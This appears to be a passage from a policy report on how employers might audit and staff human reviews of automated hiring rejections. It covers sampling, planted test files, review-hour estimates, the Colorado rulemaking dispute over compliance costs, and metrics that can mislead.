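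Software can also help choose which files to review. The re-scoring tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* could scan all 10,000 rejections before a person opens any. Reading the 5% it ranks highest would take 250 hours. The ranking method matters. An earlier design ranked decisions by how much of the score came from protected characteristics. It did worse than chance in the test on census data because it ignored how close each person was to the cut-off. The current version still detects only the proxies someone has listed. It would miss the misread dates, so it can't replace a random sample.

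Grouping similar requests can save review time. Suppose 60 of the 400 requests dispute how the tool counted experience. Reviewing them separately takes 30 hours. If one reviewer spends five hours investigating how the tool counts experience and then ten minutes on each file, the work takes 15 hours and similar applicants get similar answers. However, a mistake in the shared investigation affects all 60 people. The reviewer also still has to read what each person wrote, because an applicant may have a second complaint unrelated to experience.

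**Planted test cases.** The employer can measure a reviewer's accuracy by slipping files with known answers into her queue. Forty files, half of them wrong decisions, would take her 20 hours. The result is rough. If she catches 10 of the 20 errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the employer will have to combine results over time. It should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, without saying which files are real, and keep the test files out of its statistics. Planted cases also contain only the errors that someone thought of, so a tester who had never heard of break codes could not have invented Elena's case.

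As a rough starting point, an employer that spends 200 hours on requests might set aside another 200: 100 for a random sample, 20 for planted cases and 80 for tracing faults. If the employer finds very few errors in the sample, it can make the next one smaller.

### The dispute over cost in Colorado

The Chamber's September comment makes the fullest business case against detailed rules on review. The Chamber argued that barring software from assisting reviewers could make reviews "extremely costly and slow" for companies with thousands of adverse outcomes, and that small businesses and highly specialised fields might have no independent reviewer. It also objected that the 45-day limit allowed no extension for complex cases that required a software audit, and that suspending decisions during review could delay hiring. Crenshaw expected litigants to use detailed records of each review against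 companies in court. Large companies might absorb these costs, he argued, but small ones might give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market.

In October Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and asked it to produce one. The request is reasonable, although the Chamber's September comment gave no figure for the cost of a review either. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page had also described an earlier, formal route, under which anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication.

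Other business commenters focused on volume. NetChoice, a technology trade group, wanted the number of decisions and the size of the organisation to affect how much review is reasonable. The employment law firm Ogletree asked whether an employer with hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants would have to reconsider every decision, and what would be reasonable for one with only 15. If all 15 asked for a review, at 30 minutes each, the work would take seven and a half hours. Volume is a weak excuse for the larger employer, because using a tool to reject thousands of people has usually saved it thousands of hours of reading.

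The privacy group EPIC filed *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) in July, jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The groups expected businesses to call the law's disclosures too burdensome, and answered that the law exists to protect consumers, not to make using automated decision tools "easier on businesses". Legislators had already weakened the law considerably to help businesses. Without detailed disclosures, the groups argued, a rejected person has to prove both that a company used software and that the software affected the decision.

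They also wanted the state to rarely give companies the 60 days to fix a violation. By then someone else probably has the job, so the company can no longer undo the harm. In October, EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility for harm.

The two sides mostly discussed different costs. The Chamber counted what employers would spend, and EPIC described what people lose when they can't challenge a mistake. EPIC's July comments covered disclosure and the right to fix violations. They did not address how many hours review takes, and some of EPIC's proposals would increase those hours. For example, it wanted "adverse outcome" to mean what affected people consider adverse, which would bring in more requests. If requests doubled to 800 and the employer still spent 200 hours, each request would get 15 minutes.

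The Chamber's objection to the ban on software assistance depends even more on the number of requests. If software halved the time per case, it would save the employer in the example 100 hours a year at 400 requests, and 2,500 hours at 10,000, if every applicant asked. The ban therefore adds a modest amount of work unless requests are far more common than in the example. Staney reports that the adopted rules kept the ban. An employer that counts its requests and hours would have the specific evidence it needs to decline a review because of its cost, and it might find that reviews cost less than it feared.

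### Four more measures, and how each can mislead

**Request rate by group** can show who isn't using the process. Suppose 6% of rejected men ask for a review but only 2% of rejected women. If the tool misjudges both equally often, a wrongly rejected woman is a third as likely to get her case reviewed. But if the tool makes fewer mistakes about women, they may have less reason to ask. The employer has to compare the request rates with error rates from its random samples, but it may not know every applicant's sex or ethnicity. A low overall rate is also ambiguous, because people may be satisfied, unaware of their rights or afraid of annoying the employer.

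**Time to decision** matters because vacancies close, but an average can hide the worst cases. If a reviewer finishes 390 cases in a day each and takes four months over each of another ten, the average is about four days. A more useful figure for applicants is the share of reviews that finished while the job was still open. Pressure to be quick can also make reviews worse, since the easiest way to finish a difficult case is to confirm the first decision. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, recalls tracking how fast decisions were made but can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached one.

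**Agreement between independent reviewers** can be high even when they rarely agree on which decisions to reverse. Suppose two reviewers, each as accurate as the first reviewer in the table, assess the same 400 cases separately, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 354 cases, or 88%, mostly because both confirm the many sound rejections. At least one reviewer will want to reverse about 52 decisions, but both will want to reverse only about six of them. The employer should examine the 46 disagreements, which show where its standards are unclear. High agreement on reversals is a better sign, but reviewers with the same training may also miss the same errors.

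**Changes made to the software** show whether reviews lead to repairs. But simply counting them gives trivial changes the same weight as important ones, and an update can introduce a fault, as version 4.2 did in Elena's warehouse. No changes could mean that the software works well, that nobody traced the errors, or that the vendor ignored the reports. For each fault, the employer should record how many people it affected, how many of them got a new decision, and whether a test case that triggered the fault now produces the right result. It should repeat that test after every update.
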